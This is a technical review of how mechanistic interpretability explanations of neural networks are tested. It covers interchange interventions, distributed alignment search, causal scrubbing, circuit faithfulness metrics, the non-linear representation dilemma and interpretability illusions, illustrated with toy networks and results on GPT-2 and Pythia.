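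The paper then uses the subspaces to test a more surprising claim, that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 before converting 14 to February. When activations from a question about months were copied into a plain addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. Copying in the other direction produced the right month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. This is stronger evidence than a high IIA, because the subspaces were fitted separately for each task and nothing in the training rewarded success across tasks. The paper does not report swaps that take the month from one prompt and the offset from another, which would test whether the two input subspaces are separate.

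In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared high-level models that combine their variables differently. To decide whether 110 cm is more than 1.2 m, a language model could convert both lengths to one scale, or it could combine two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact difference between the lengths explained 69% of the variance in the model's preference, and the two cues explained 82%. For nearly equal lengths, the figures were 2% and 76%, but part of that gap arises because the exact difference barely varies among such lengths.

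Those figures come from regressions on the model's outputs, which don't test its mechanism. Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on subspaces aligned with the two cues and report that the answers shifted in the expected direction. This is a weaker criterion than IIA, which counts an intervention as successful only if the model gives the predicted answer.

Fitting variables one by one can leave it unclear which variable each subspace represents. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied why models sometimes use the wrong pronoun for a person in a story. They used Boundless DAS to fit a subspace for each of three mechanisms: remembering the pronoun given for that person, repeating the most recent pronoun, and following the stereotype for the person's occupation. They tested each subspace on datasets designed to isolate each mechanism.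 The recency subspace behaved differently from the other two, which largely overlapped. The subspace for remembering the person's pronoun did not score highest on the dataset meant to isolate that mechanism in any of the six models.

A weighted mixture of the three mechanisms predicts 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. But Trinley and colleagues built it from swaps of whole activation vectors, so its success doesn't show that anyone can set the three subspaces independently.

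### What a low score can mean

This approach again had little success with carrying in addition in 2026. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied multi-digit addition in versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. Probes could read the carry from the activations. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to swap the incoming carry at one column, on problems where this should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, the model gave the predicted answer once (1.6%) after supervised fine-tuning and eight times (12.5%) after the full training. Replacing all the layer 27 activations at the eight tokens before the calculation never produced the predicted answer.

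These percentages look far worse than the benchmark's 65%, but the two tests differ. Dalton required the whole answer to match and chose only pairs with opposite carries, so a swap that did nothing always failed. On the benchmark, some swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that does nothing passes in those cases.

The null results may mean that the high-level model is wrong, for instance because the network never computes a carry. The variable may also exist at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear subspace can't capture, or the search may have stopped at a poor rotation. Dalton fairly says that the null results can't distinguish between these explanations, but other experiments suggest ways to narrow them down.

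Testing a rival hypothesis at the same site helps to identify a wrong high-level model. In the equality network, the first object's identity scored about 0.5 in the same layer where the two relations scored up to 1.00, so the low score did not come from a general problem with the site or the search method. Testing every layer helps to identify a wrong site. The two relations scored at most 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third, probably because the network had already combined them. Someone who tested only those two layers would have rejected a good explanation.

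A failed search is the hardest cause of a low score to rule out. Trying different random starts helps, and so does testing a network in which the variable is easier to find. Chang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to add two 4-bit numbers one column at a time, and DAS located its three internal carries with an average IIA of 0.991. DAS can therefore find a carry, though this network has only 16 numbers in its state and is much easier to search than a language model with 7 billion parameters. A middling score can also mean that the explanation holds on some inputs and fails on others.

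When each variable passes alone but the joint swap fails, the subspaces from separate searches may overlap, or the high-level model may leave out an interaction, either between the variables or with the remainder. Refitting all the variables within a single rotation removes the overlap. If joint swaps still fail on new inputs while single swaps succeed, a missing interaction is the more likely explanation. Reporting single and joint scores separately would show the gap between them, which the mixed average in the original DAS experiments can hide.

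## What must be tested about the components an explanation leaves out?

Someone who uses three variables to explain a network usually also implies that the unmapped components don't matter. Constructive abstraction doesn't include this claim, as the majority network showed, so the claim needs a separate test. IIA scores only swaps of mapped components, so it tests the claim only indirectly.

When a researcher swaps a mapped component, the unmapped components keep their values from the base input. If those components also carry the answer, the model still gives the old answer and the swap fails. But such a swap never changes one unmapped component without the others, so it can miss an interaction among them.

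A researcher who tests the unmapped components has to change the right ones while the mapped component is in the right state. For example, suppose a network has two input bits, x and z. Unit m copies x, units a and b both copy z, and the output is 1 if m is 1 or if a and b differ. Since a and b agree on every input, the output always equals x. The hypothesis that the output equals m and that a and b don't matter passes all 16 swaps of m. Yet if m is 0, changing a alone turns the output to 1. Changing a and b together has no effect, and neither does changing a when m is 1. The IOI circuit leaves out 118 heads, which is too many to test every combination.

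### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, derives such tests mechanically from the hypothesis. It represents the network as a graph of computations and the high-level model as a smaller graph, and maps each node of the smaller graph to a node of the larger one. The researcher may first rewrite the network's graph, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

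The algorithm then replaces every activation that the hypothesis allows it to replace. It works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each mapped component that feeds the output, pick a random input on which the corresponding high-level variable has the same value as on the reference.
3. Repeat step 2 for the components that feed that one, with the newly picked input as the reference, and so on back to the network's input.
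4. For the unmapped components that feed any of these nodes, pick a random input without restriction and use their activations from it.
5. Compute the output from all these activations, repeat with many reference inputs, and average the result.

If the hypothesis is right, the average should stay close to the intact network's. The algorithm follows each path separately, so one component can pass different activations to different later components. In Redwood's largest hypothesis, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

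Geiger and colleagues' 2025 theory covers both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, but the two methods can give different results. The table shows how often the example network gives the predicted output, both when all combinations of x and z are equally common and when z is always 0.

| Test | z varies | z is always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap m | 100% | 100% |
| Take a and b from one random input | 100% | 100% |
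| Take a and b from separate random inputs | 75% | 100% |
| Overwrite a and b with separate random bits | 75% | 75% |

By default, causal scrubbing uses one random input for all the unmapped components that feed the same node, as in the second row, so it accepts the hypothesis. Sampling a and b separately makes them differ half the time, and the output is then wrong if m is 0. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, treats joint and separate sampling as tests of different hypotheses. Separate sampling tests the more specific one, but it also breaks correlations that the network may depend on, and the result depends on how the researcher divides the network into nodes. The failure in the third row matters to someone who plans to edit b, but not to someone who only wants to predict answers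 to ordinary inputs.

Causal scrubbing is also weaker than interchange interventions in one respect, because it never changes the value of a high-level variable and so doesn't check what happens when m goes from 0 to 1. At the extreme, a hypothesis can state that every component matters and carries the entire input. Such a hypothesis permits no replacements that could change anything, so it passes without being tested.

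### The share of performance recovered

Redwood usually measures the average loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, and converts it into a percentage:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the inputs.

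One test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance when it included an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included an account of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. The score falls because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements.

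These percentages look better than they are because the baseline loss is so high. The intact model's loss is 0.0003. If half the strings are balanced and the model is equally confident about all of them, shuffling the labels raises the loss to about 4.1. A model that gave every string a 50% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.69, so it would recover about 83%. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, including the confident ones. They warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and use it to help compare losses.

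Redwood also studied induction heads in a two-layer language model. The simplest hypothesis, that such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, recovered 35% of the loss. A revised hypothesis, in which the head can compare three consecutive tokens and use more information from the first layer, recovered 86%. But each of these changes also exempts some activations from resampling, so part of the increase may come from a weaker test instead of a better explanation.

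Few researchers took up the method. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He suspected that others had avoided the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. A reply to his review cited successful uses on toy models, including one where a published account of modular arithmetic held up well.

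### Errors that cancel in the average

Comparing average losses can hide large changes on individual inputs. If a network's losses on two inputs are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1, the average is still 2. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance even though it gets the loss wrong on both inputs.

Redwood Research describes two ways this could happen in practice. Some components may suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply, as the Negative Name Mover Heads might. On a dataset where the heuristic always applies, these components only hurt performance. If the hypothesis leaves them out, resampling them improves the score and can offset damage elsewhere. Sampling correlated components separately can also remove noise. For example, if two terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4, but only 2 if they come from separate inputs. If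 that variation was hurting performance, the scrubbed network does better than it should.

As a remedy, Redwood proposes an adversarial process in which a second party may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. In the first case, the second party would add the inhibiting components to the hypothesis, so the algorithm would stop scrambling them and the hidden damage would show. This works only if the second party finds those components.

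One could also compare the outputs input by input, as IIA does. Chan and colleagues chose not to compare full distributions because an explanation would then have to cover the network's noise as well. For example, a network with random weights does nothing interesting but still produces particular outputs. They add that matching every output wouldn't show that the claims about the network's internals are right. Both points are fair, but an explanation of why the loss is low doesn't yet explain why the network gave a particular answer, and comparing averages is not enough to test an explanation of that answer.

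### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

Circuit researchers usually make a simpler claim, that a set of components is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues used three criteria to evaluate this claim in their IOI paper. Let F(C) be the network's average score when every component outside C is ablated, and let N be the set of all components.

- *Faithfulness*: F(C) is close to F(N), so the circuit alone performs like the whole network.
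- *Completeness*: for every subset K of C, F(C without K) is close to F(N without K), so the circuit and the network respond alike to the same damage.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the others such that removing v changes the score substantially once K is gone.

The tests use subsets K because components can interact. Suppose A and B both copy an input bit x, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. Let F be the share of correct answers, with ablation setting a unit to 0. The circuit {A} is faithful, because A alone gives the right answer, but it isn't complete. When A is removed, the network still answers correctly through B, while the circuit always outputs 0 and is right half the time. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because removing B lowers F once A is gone, even though removing B alone changes nothing.

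So a circuit can be faithful even if it leaves out its backup components, and the omission shows only when the circuit is damaged. The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a selection. When they searched for subsets that would expose gaps in completeness, they found that some remained.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria of this kind into statistical tests. They asked whether a circuit performs as well as the whole network, whether removing it destroys the network's ability to do the task, and whether it contains anything superfluous. They tested two circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The hand-built circuits had the ideal properties, but the others had them only to varying degrees.

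The score also depends on the ablation method. In the OR network, the circuit {A} answers correctly 100% of the time if B is set to 0, but only 75% of the time if B comes from a random input. If B is set to its average of 0.5, the score depends on how the network computes OR, even among networks that behave identically on ordinary inputs. A network that adds A and B and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 0.75 scores 100%, while one with a threshold of 0.25 always outputs 1 and scores 50%.

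Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor choices of this kind changed the scores of published circuits considerably. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, later documentation for testing software, likewise describes its patching score as dependent on both the ablation method and the prompts. The 2026 measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues support this conclusion, since changing only the corrupted names changed the ranking of the heads in GPT-2 small.

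Chan and colleagues argue for resampling with an example of a backup module. A network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but training sometimes switched M2 off, so the network learned to use M3 instead. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so M2 appears not to matter. Resampling replaces M2's activation with one from another input, which leaves M3 inactive, and performance drops. This tests whether the information in M2 matters on the current input. Someone who wants to delete M2 needs the zeroing test, because it shows whether the network can do without the module.

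### A benchmark of known explanations

We can't tell which test is right about GPT-2 without already knowing the correct explanation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore collected ten systems with undisputed high-level explanations. They include a simulated gas explained by the gas laws, individual animals explained by the predator–prey equations, a gene network explained by a two-valued rule, and a historical processor described at the level of transistors, gates and instructions. For each system, the researchers also made broken explanations as controls, for example by replacing XOR with OR in an adder or by raising the gas's density until the ideal gas law no longer holds.

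The researchers compared more than thirty metrics. Some compare only outputs, while others compare sensitivity to inputs, the information in internal states, or the effects of interventions. After rescaling the metrics to run from 0 to 1, they required an error of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. Metrics based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid explanations from broken ones and applied to the most systems. The comparison did not include causal scrubbing.

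The paper's own metric is the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE). In the notation of constructive abstraction, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[D\big(H_{\omega(i)}(Y),\; \tau(N_i(Y))\big)\Big].$$

N is now the detailed system, i is a random intervention on it, Y is the set of high-level variables to compare, and D is a measure of distance such as the squared error. A perfect abstraction scores 0. The random interventions often set several variables at once. Some also overwrite the unmapped variables with noise. This overwriting has no counterpart in the high-level model, so it should leave Y unchanged. One version of the metric picks a high-level intervention and finds a matching one in the system, and the other picks an intervention in the system and finds a matching high-level one.

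The score is graded. For the ideal gas law, it was 0.02 in a thin gas and close to 1 in a dense one.

Six small controls test the metrics on subtler errors. The table shows whether each metric's scores differed significantly between the valid and the broken explanation over 100 runs.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unmapped resource scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
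| 2. Two unmapped variables feed the output through XOR | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. An intermediate value is wrong and a later step corrects it | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4. A variable wrongly appears to pass on an effect | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5. The rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6. A variable that passes on an effect appears not to | Missed | Detected | Detected |

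The second control is the earlier example network with z always at 0. Swapping m never reveals the error, and neither would resampling from the dataset, because a and b never vary there. Revealing the error requires setting them to values that no input produces.

In the third control, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3. IIA sets m in each model to the value that model computes from the source input, so the explanation's two errors cancel and the outputs agree. CAE sets m to the same number in both models. If m is 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

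Méloux and colleagues report that IIA detects the error in the fifth control but misses the one in the sixth. Both results are puzzling. An ordinary interchange intervention copies only values that inputs produce, so it should miss the fifth error. In the sixth control, swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so the intervention should detect the error. Their description of the implementation doesn't explain either result. This doesn't affect the first three controls, where the definition of IIA predicts the reported failures.

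### From hand-built systems to trained networks

Méloux and colleagues conclude that causal metrics are reliable only if they also intervene on unmapped variables. The evidence for the need to intervene on unmapped variables comes almost entirely from the first two controls. Most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables, so the two forms of CAE are the same test there. The paper names the adder and the gene network as the exceptions, but it also states that the adder has no unmapped variables.

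The reason is that the researchers classified many components as *internal* and exempted them. For instance, the wires inside the adder are not part of any high-level variable, but they help compute the result, so overwriting them would break the computation. The exemption is sensible for an adder because its design is known. In a trained network, a researcher would have to decide which of the remaining components are internal and which are irrelevant, and could avoid testing an inconvenient head by calling it internal.

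None of the ten systems is a trained neural network. The only transformer is a compiled Tracr program that ranks three tokens, and its alignment covers only the input tokens and the output ranks. Its broken explanations reverse the comparison or add noise to the residual stream. Nothing there resembles the IOI circuit, where heads outside the circuit help or harm the answer depending on whether the circuit is intact. The benchmark can therefore rule out a metric that misses simple errors, but a metric that passes could still fail on a language model.

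Noise is a particular problem in trained networks. Chan and colleagues take "doesn't matter" to mean that a component's activations carry no information relevant to the task, and resampling is the better test of that claim. They point out that if it meant the network never uses the activations, one could test it by replacing them with huge numbers. This would break almost any real network, so every explanation that leaves anything out would fail. A mild case of the problem occurred in the benchmark's fifth control, where noise in the unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into the states where the explanations disagree. This raised the valid explanation's error and made the broken explanation harder to distinguish from it.

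For a trained network, a researcher can use activations from other inputs instead of noise. The test should set all the unmapped components to activations from one input, then set separate groups of them to activations from different inputs. Each version should be run with the mapped variables unchanged and again with them swapped. In the example network with z varying, the error appears only when the groups are sampled separately and m is 0. If a and b never vary in the dataset, the researcher needs new inputs on which they do.

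## Can an explanation pass the tests when the network does not work that way?

An explanation can account for every component that matters and still credit the network with a computation it doesn't perform. The alignment between the explanation's variables and the network's activations can cause this. For many swaps, the researcher converts the activations into new coordinates, with one group for each variable, makes the swap, and converts them back. If the conversion is complicated enough, the conversion itself can compute the answer the explanation predicts and write it into the network.

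### When the alignment computes the answer

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small circuit for the matching-pairs task where an explanation passes the tests even though the circuit does not work that way. Unit D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. Unit D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. No other unit uses D₁. The high-level model instead computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers True if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

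One can still align the two. Let B₁ be the value of D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. This gives the right value of both variables on every input. Suppose both pairs match on the base, so that D₁ = D₂ = 1, and the first pair doesn't match on the source. The swap sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1. Converting back sets D₁ to 0, and D₂ must also become 0 because B₂ = 1 means the two are equal. The circuit then outputs False, as the high-level model predicts. Joint swaps don't expose the problem either, because the conversion sets D₂ to the predicted answer for any two sources.

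Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an alignment of this sort exists for almost any network and algorithm. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
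- The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If these hold and the alignment can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, the algorithm passes every interchange intervention, including joint ones. The proof builds the alignment one layer at a time:

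1. List the activations that the layer can have before anyone intervenes on it. There are countably many. Give each a new set of coordinates, chosen so that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. There are enough real numbers to do this. Every single coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and so the value of every variable.
2. Assign one coordinate to each variable. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs and usually produces a combination that isn't on the list.
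3. Work out from those coordinates what the algorithm should output after the swap. Many activations make the network give that output, so pick one that is still unused and convert the combination into it.

The result is a lookup table with an entry for each possible swap. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such an alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs.

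### Untrained networks that pass

They therefore tried to learn such alignments by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible network, a neural network whose output always determines its input. On the matching-pairs task, rotations gave much lower scores in the third hidden layer than in the first, as in the original experiments. With the more flexible alignment, the high-level model with both relations scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The same high-level model also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights. A researcher using the flexible alignment would have lost the evidence that the relations are in the first layer, and would have seemed to find them even in an untrained network.

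The result on IOI was more extreme. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues aligned it with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but models of every size reached 100% IIA before any training, and the two smallest scored lower afterward.

These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still score highly because IIA measures only the output after a swap. When an input is paired with itself, the swap changes nothing and can't correct a wrong answer, but a random sample contains few such pairs. In all other pairs, the alignment can supply the answer.

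The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, so its score can't be used to tell when the model learned. With four layers, IIA dipped at step 1,000, and with one or two layers it became perfect only later. With rotations, IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. Training seems to make the variable easier to find, but we can see this only when we restrict the alignment.

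In a further experiment, the researchers fitted the alignment on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. IIA was low, although the alignments had worked on new sentences with familiar names. Splitting the data by name is easy and tests the alignment much more strictly than holding out random sentences. It also helps to fit the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also scores 100%, the trained network's score of 100% is not evidence for the explanation.

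### Which alignments may count

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear alignments may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if arbitrary alignments are allowed, every explanation passes. They see no principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes.

In a similar, much earlier debate, the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the computation's states, because such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also stand in the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues develop this reply by proposing that a system implements an algorithm if some translation from a permitted class puts the system into new variables, and the algorithm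 is a constructive abstraction of the translated system. The theorem shows that even this causal requirement excludes very little when the class contains every invertible function.

They accept the consequence. Someone who knows the translation can control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts, and can change one variable without disturbing the others. On a view of causation based on intervention, they argue, this is enough for implementation. (They also write that even multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn the required translations. That was true of one high-level model for matching pairs, which stores the identity of the first object, but most of the other attempts succeeded.)

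They deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. People usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, after more training, or on a task nobody has fully specified, rather than understand a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If we explain how a child handles pairs of shapes and faces by saying that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgments, we would expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong, or at least too broad. The alignment for D₁ and D₂ doesn't support that kind of expectation, because the circuit never uses a judgment about the second pair.

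This standard is sensible, but it can't be applied to an alignment in isolation, and much depends on which new inputs the researcher tries. Requiring linearity is more convenient, and it does rule out the alignment for D₁ and D₂. After a swap along rotated axes, the new value of D₂ is a sum in which its old value never has a negative weight. To match the high-level model, D₂ would have to change from 1 to 0 in some swaps and from 0 to 1 in others that differ only in D₂'s old value. This is impossible because raising the old value never lowers the sum.

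There is also a positive reason to expect linear representations. If a linear map can extract a variable from the activations, later layers can probably extract it too. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. They also cite work in which variables located by linear methods helped to predict a model's answers to variants of a task.

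But using a linear alignment doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Sutter and colleagues found that linear alignments sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, so these alignments may also be partly learning the task. They say the close match between linear scores and the model's progress inclines them towards linear representations, but they can't justify this formally. A linear swap can also give the right answer by a route the network doesn't normally use.

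### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number x to its output. The network's three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from h₃.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the direction (1, 1, 0) replaces the sum of h₁ and h₂ but keeps their difference. The sum changes from 1 to 5, so each unit rises by 2. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap gives the source's output for any base and source, so the direction passes every test for carrying x. But the variation comes from h₁, which does not affect the output, and the swap moves it into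 h₂, which is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an *interpretability illusion*.

| Swapped from x = 5 into x = 1 | New state | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |
| h₁ and h₂ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Swapping h₁ and h₂ completely changes nothing, even though they contain the direction that seemed to carry x, because the opposite direction cancels its effect. Every effect here is additive, so this kind of false positive doesn't require interaction.

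Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They studied the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-Inhibition Heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect later layers. They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream after it, then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

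| Swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping only the MLP direction removes almost half the preference for the right name, while swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that nothing reads. If the direction were the MLP's normal way of passing on the position, leaving out that part should make little difference. Before the swap, the MLP's output barely distinguishes the two name orders along the direction that steers the Name Mover Heads, but afterwards it distinguishes them strongly.

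This is a false positive for a measure based on logits. The direction would have failed on IIA, since it changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure, arguing that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

### The reply, and the role of the training objective

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

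The toy network supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can rotate its hidden layer so that the suspicious direction becomes the axis that carries x to the output, while the other two axes become a disconnected unit and a dormant one. The layer's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the original axes. In a transformer, however, such a rotation would mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, which are separate components. Calling the direction an illusion therefore depends on accepting that division. Anyone who claims that this MLP normally passes the position of the repeated name to later layers has already accepted it, and the table counts against that claim. The weaker claim, that the direction can be used to steer the answer, is correct.

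In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as the direction (1, −1, 0) does above. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for the whole state.

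Much of this excess comes from the objective. DAS is usually trained to make the predicted answer as likely as possible after a swap, so it favours directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally cancel. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Makelov and colleagues had likewise trained their directions to change the logit difference as much as possible, and even the residual-stream direction they treat as faithful has a larger effect than the whole stream.

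An excess is a reason to find out what the rest of the layer does, but it doesn't prove an illusion, since the layer may contain both a real signal and something that opposes it. The excess may not show up in IIA at all, because once the answer has changed, a larger effect doesn't change the score.

### States that no input produces

No input to the toy network can produce the state (3, 2, 1). The same is true of (1, 0, 5), which results from swapping the genuine carrier h₃. Grant and colleagues study such *divergent* states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call the divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways.

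Joint swaps make divergence more likely when the components normally vary together. Suppose five units each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. One standard way to measure how unusual a state h is takes these correlations into account:

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu),$$

where μ is the average state and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The average of d² depends on where the five values come from:

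| Source of the five values | Average d² |
|---|---|
| All from one input | 5.0 |
| One from a second input, four from the base | 19.1 |
| Each from a different input | 40.2 |

If the units were uncorrelated, all three rows would be 5, but real variables rarely are. In the majority network, three units copy one bit, so only two of their eight possible states ever occur. A swap that takes each unit's value from a separate random input produces one of those two states a quarter of the time.

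A swap's distance from the network's ordinary states doesn't by itself show whether the swap is misleading. In the toy network, setting h₁ to 100 produces a very unusual state but doesn't change the output, while setting h₂ to 2 changes the output by 4. The illusory swap produces a state slightly closer to the nearest ordinary state than the swap of h₃ does (a distance of 2.4 versus 2.8).

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training the alignment, to keep swapped states close to ordinary ones. In the toy network, such a penalty would favour the direction (1, 0, 1). Swapping along that direction gives (5, 0, 5), which is exactly the state for an input of 5, so the swap can't use the dormant unit. The penalty is an improvement when ordinary inputs cover all the combinations of variables one wants to test.

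If two components always change together, penalizing states that no input produces conflicts with the purpose of the test. Any measurement of their interaction has to separate them, which creates such a state, and their separate roles can't be identified from ordinary states alone. It is better to look for inputs on which the components change separately. If none exist, a joint swap can still test how the network is wired, but not how it handles ordinary inputs.

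### Several explanations that all pass

Even with simple alignments and no dormant pathways, the tests may not single out one explanation. Suppose a network's hidden units hold the numbers x, y and z, and the output adds all three in one step. If we group the units for x and y, the algorithm "add x and y, then add z" is an exact constructive abstraction of the network. If we instead group y and z, or x and z, the same is true of the algorithm that adds that pair first. All three algorithms score 100% on every single and joint swap, although the network doesn't add any pair first. The tests establish that the output depends on each pair only through its sum, but they don't establish the order of the steps.

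In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute logical functions. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux's team found that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva say that the relation between algorithms and circuits is also many-to-many.

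The majority network has more than one valid circuit. If excluded units are set to 0, four of the eight subsets of A, B and C give the right answer on every input: the three pairs and the full set. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would return one of the pairs, and the data would give no reason to prefer it over the other two.

More than one explanation can also fit the same circuit. Suppose one hidden unit computes a OR b, another computes a AND b, and the network outputs 1 only if the first is on and the second is off. The network therefore computes a XOR b. The second unit is never on without the first, so ordinary inputs produce only three of the four combinations of hidden values. Two of the 16 two-input gates fit those three: "first AND NOT second" and "first XOR second". Copying the second unit's value from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) distinguishes them, because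 the network outputs 0 and XOR would give 1. But this evidence comes from a state that the network never enters without intervention.

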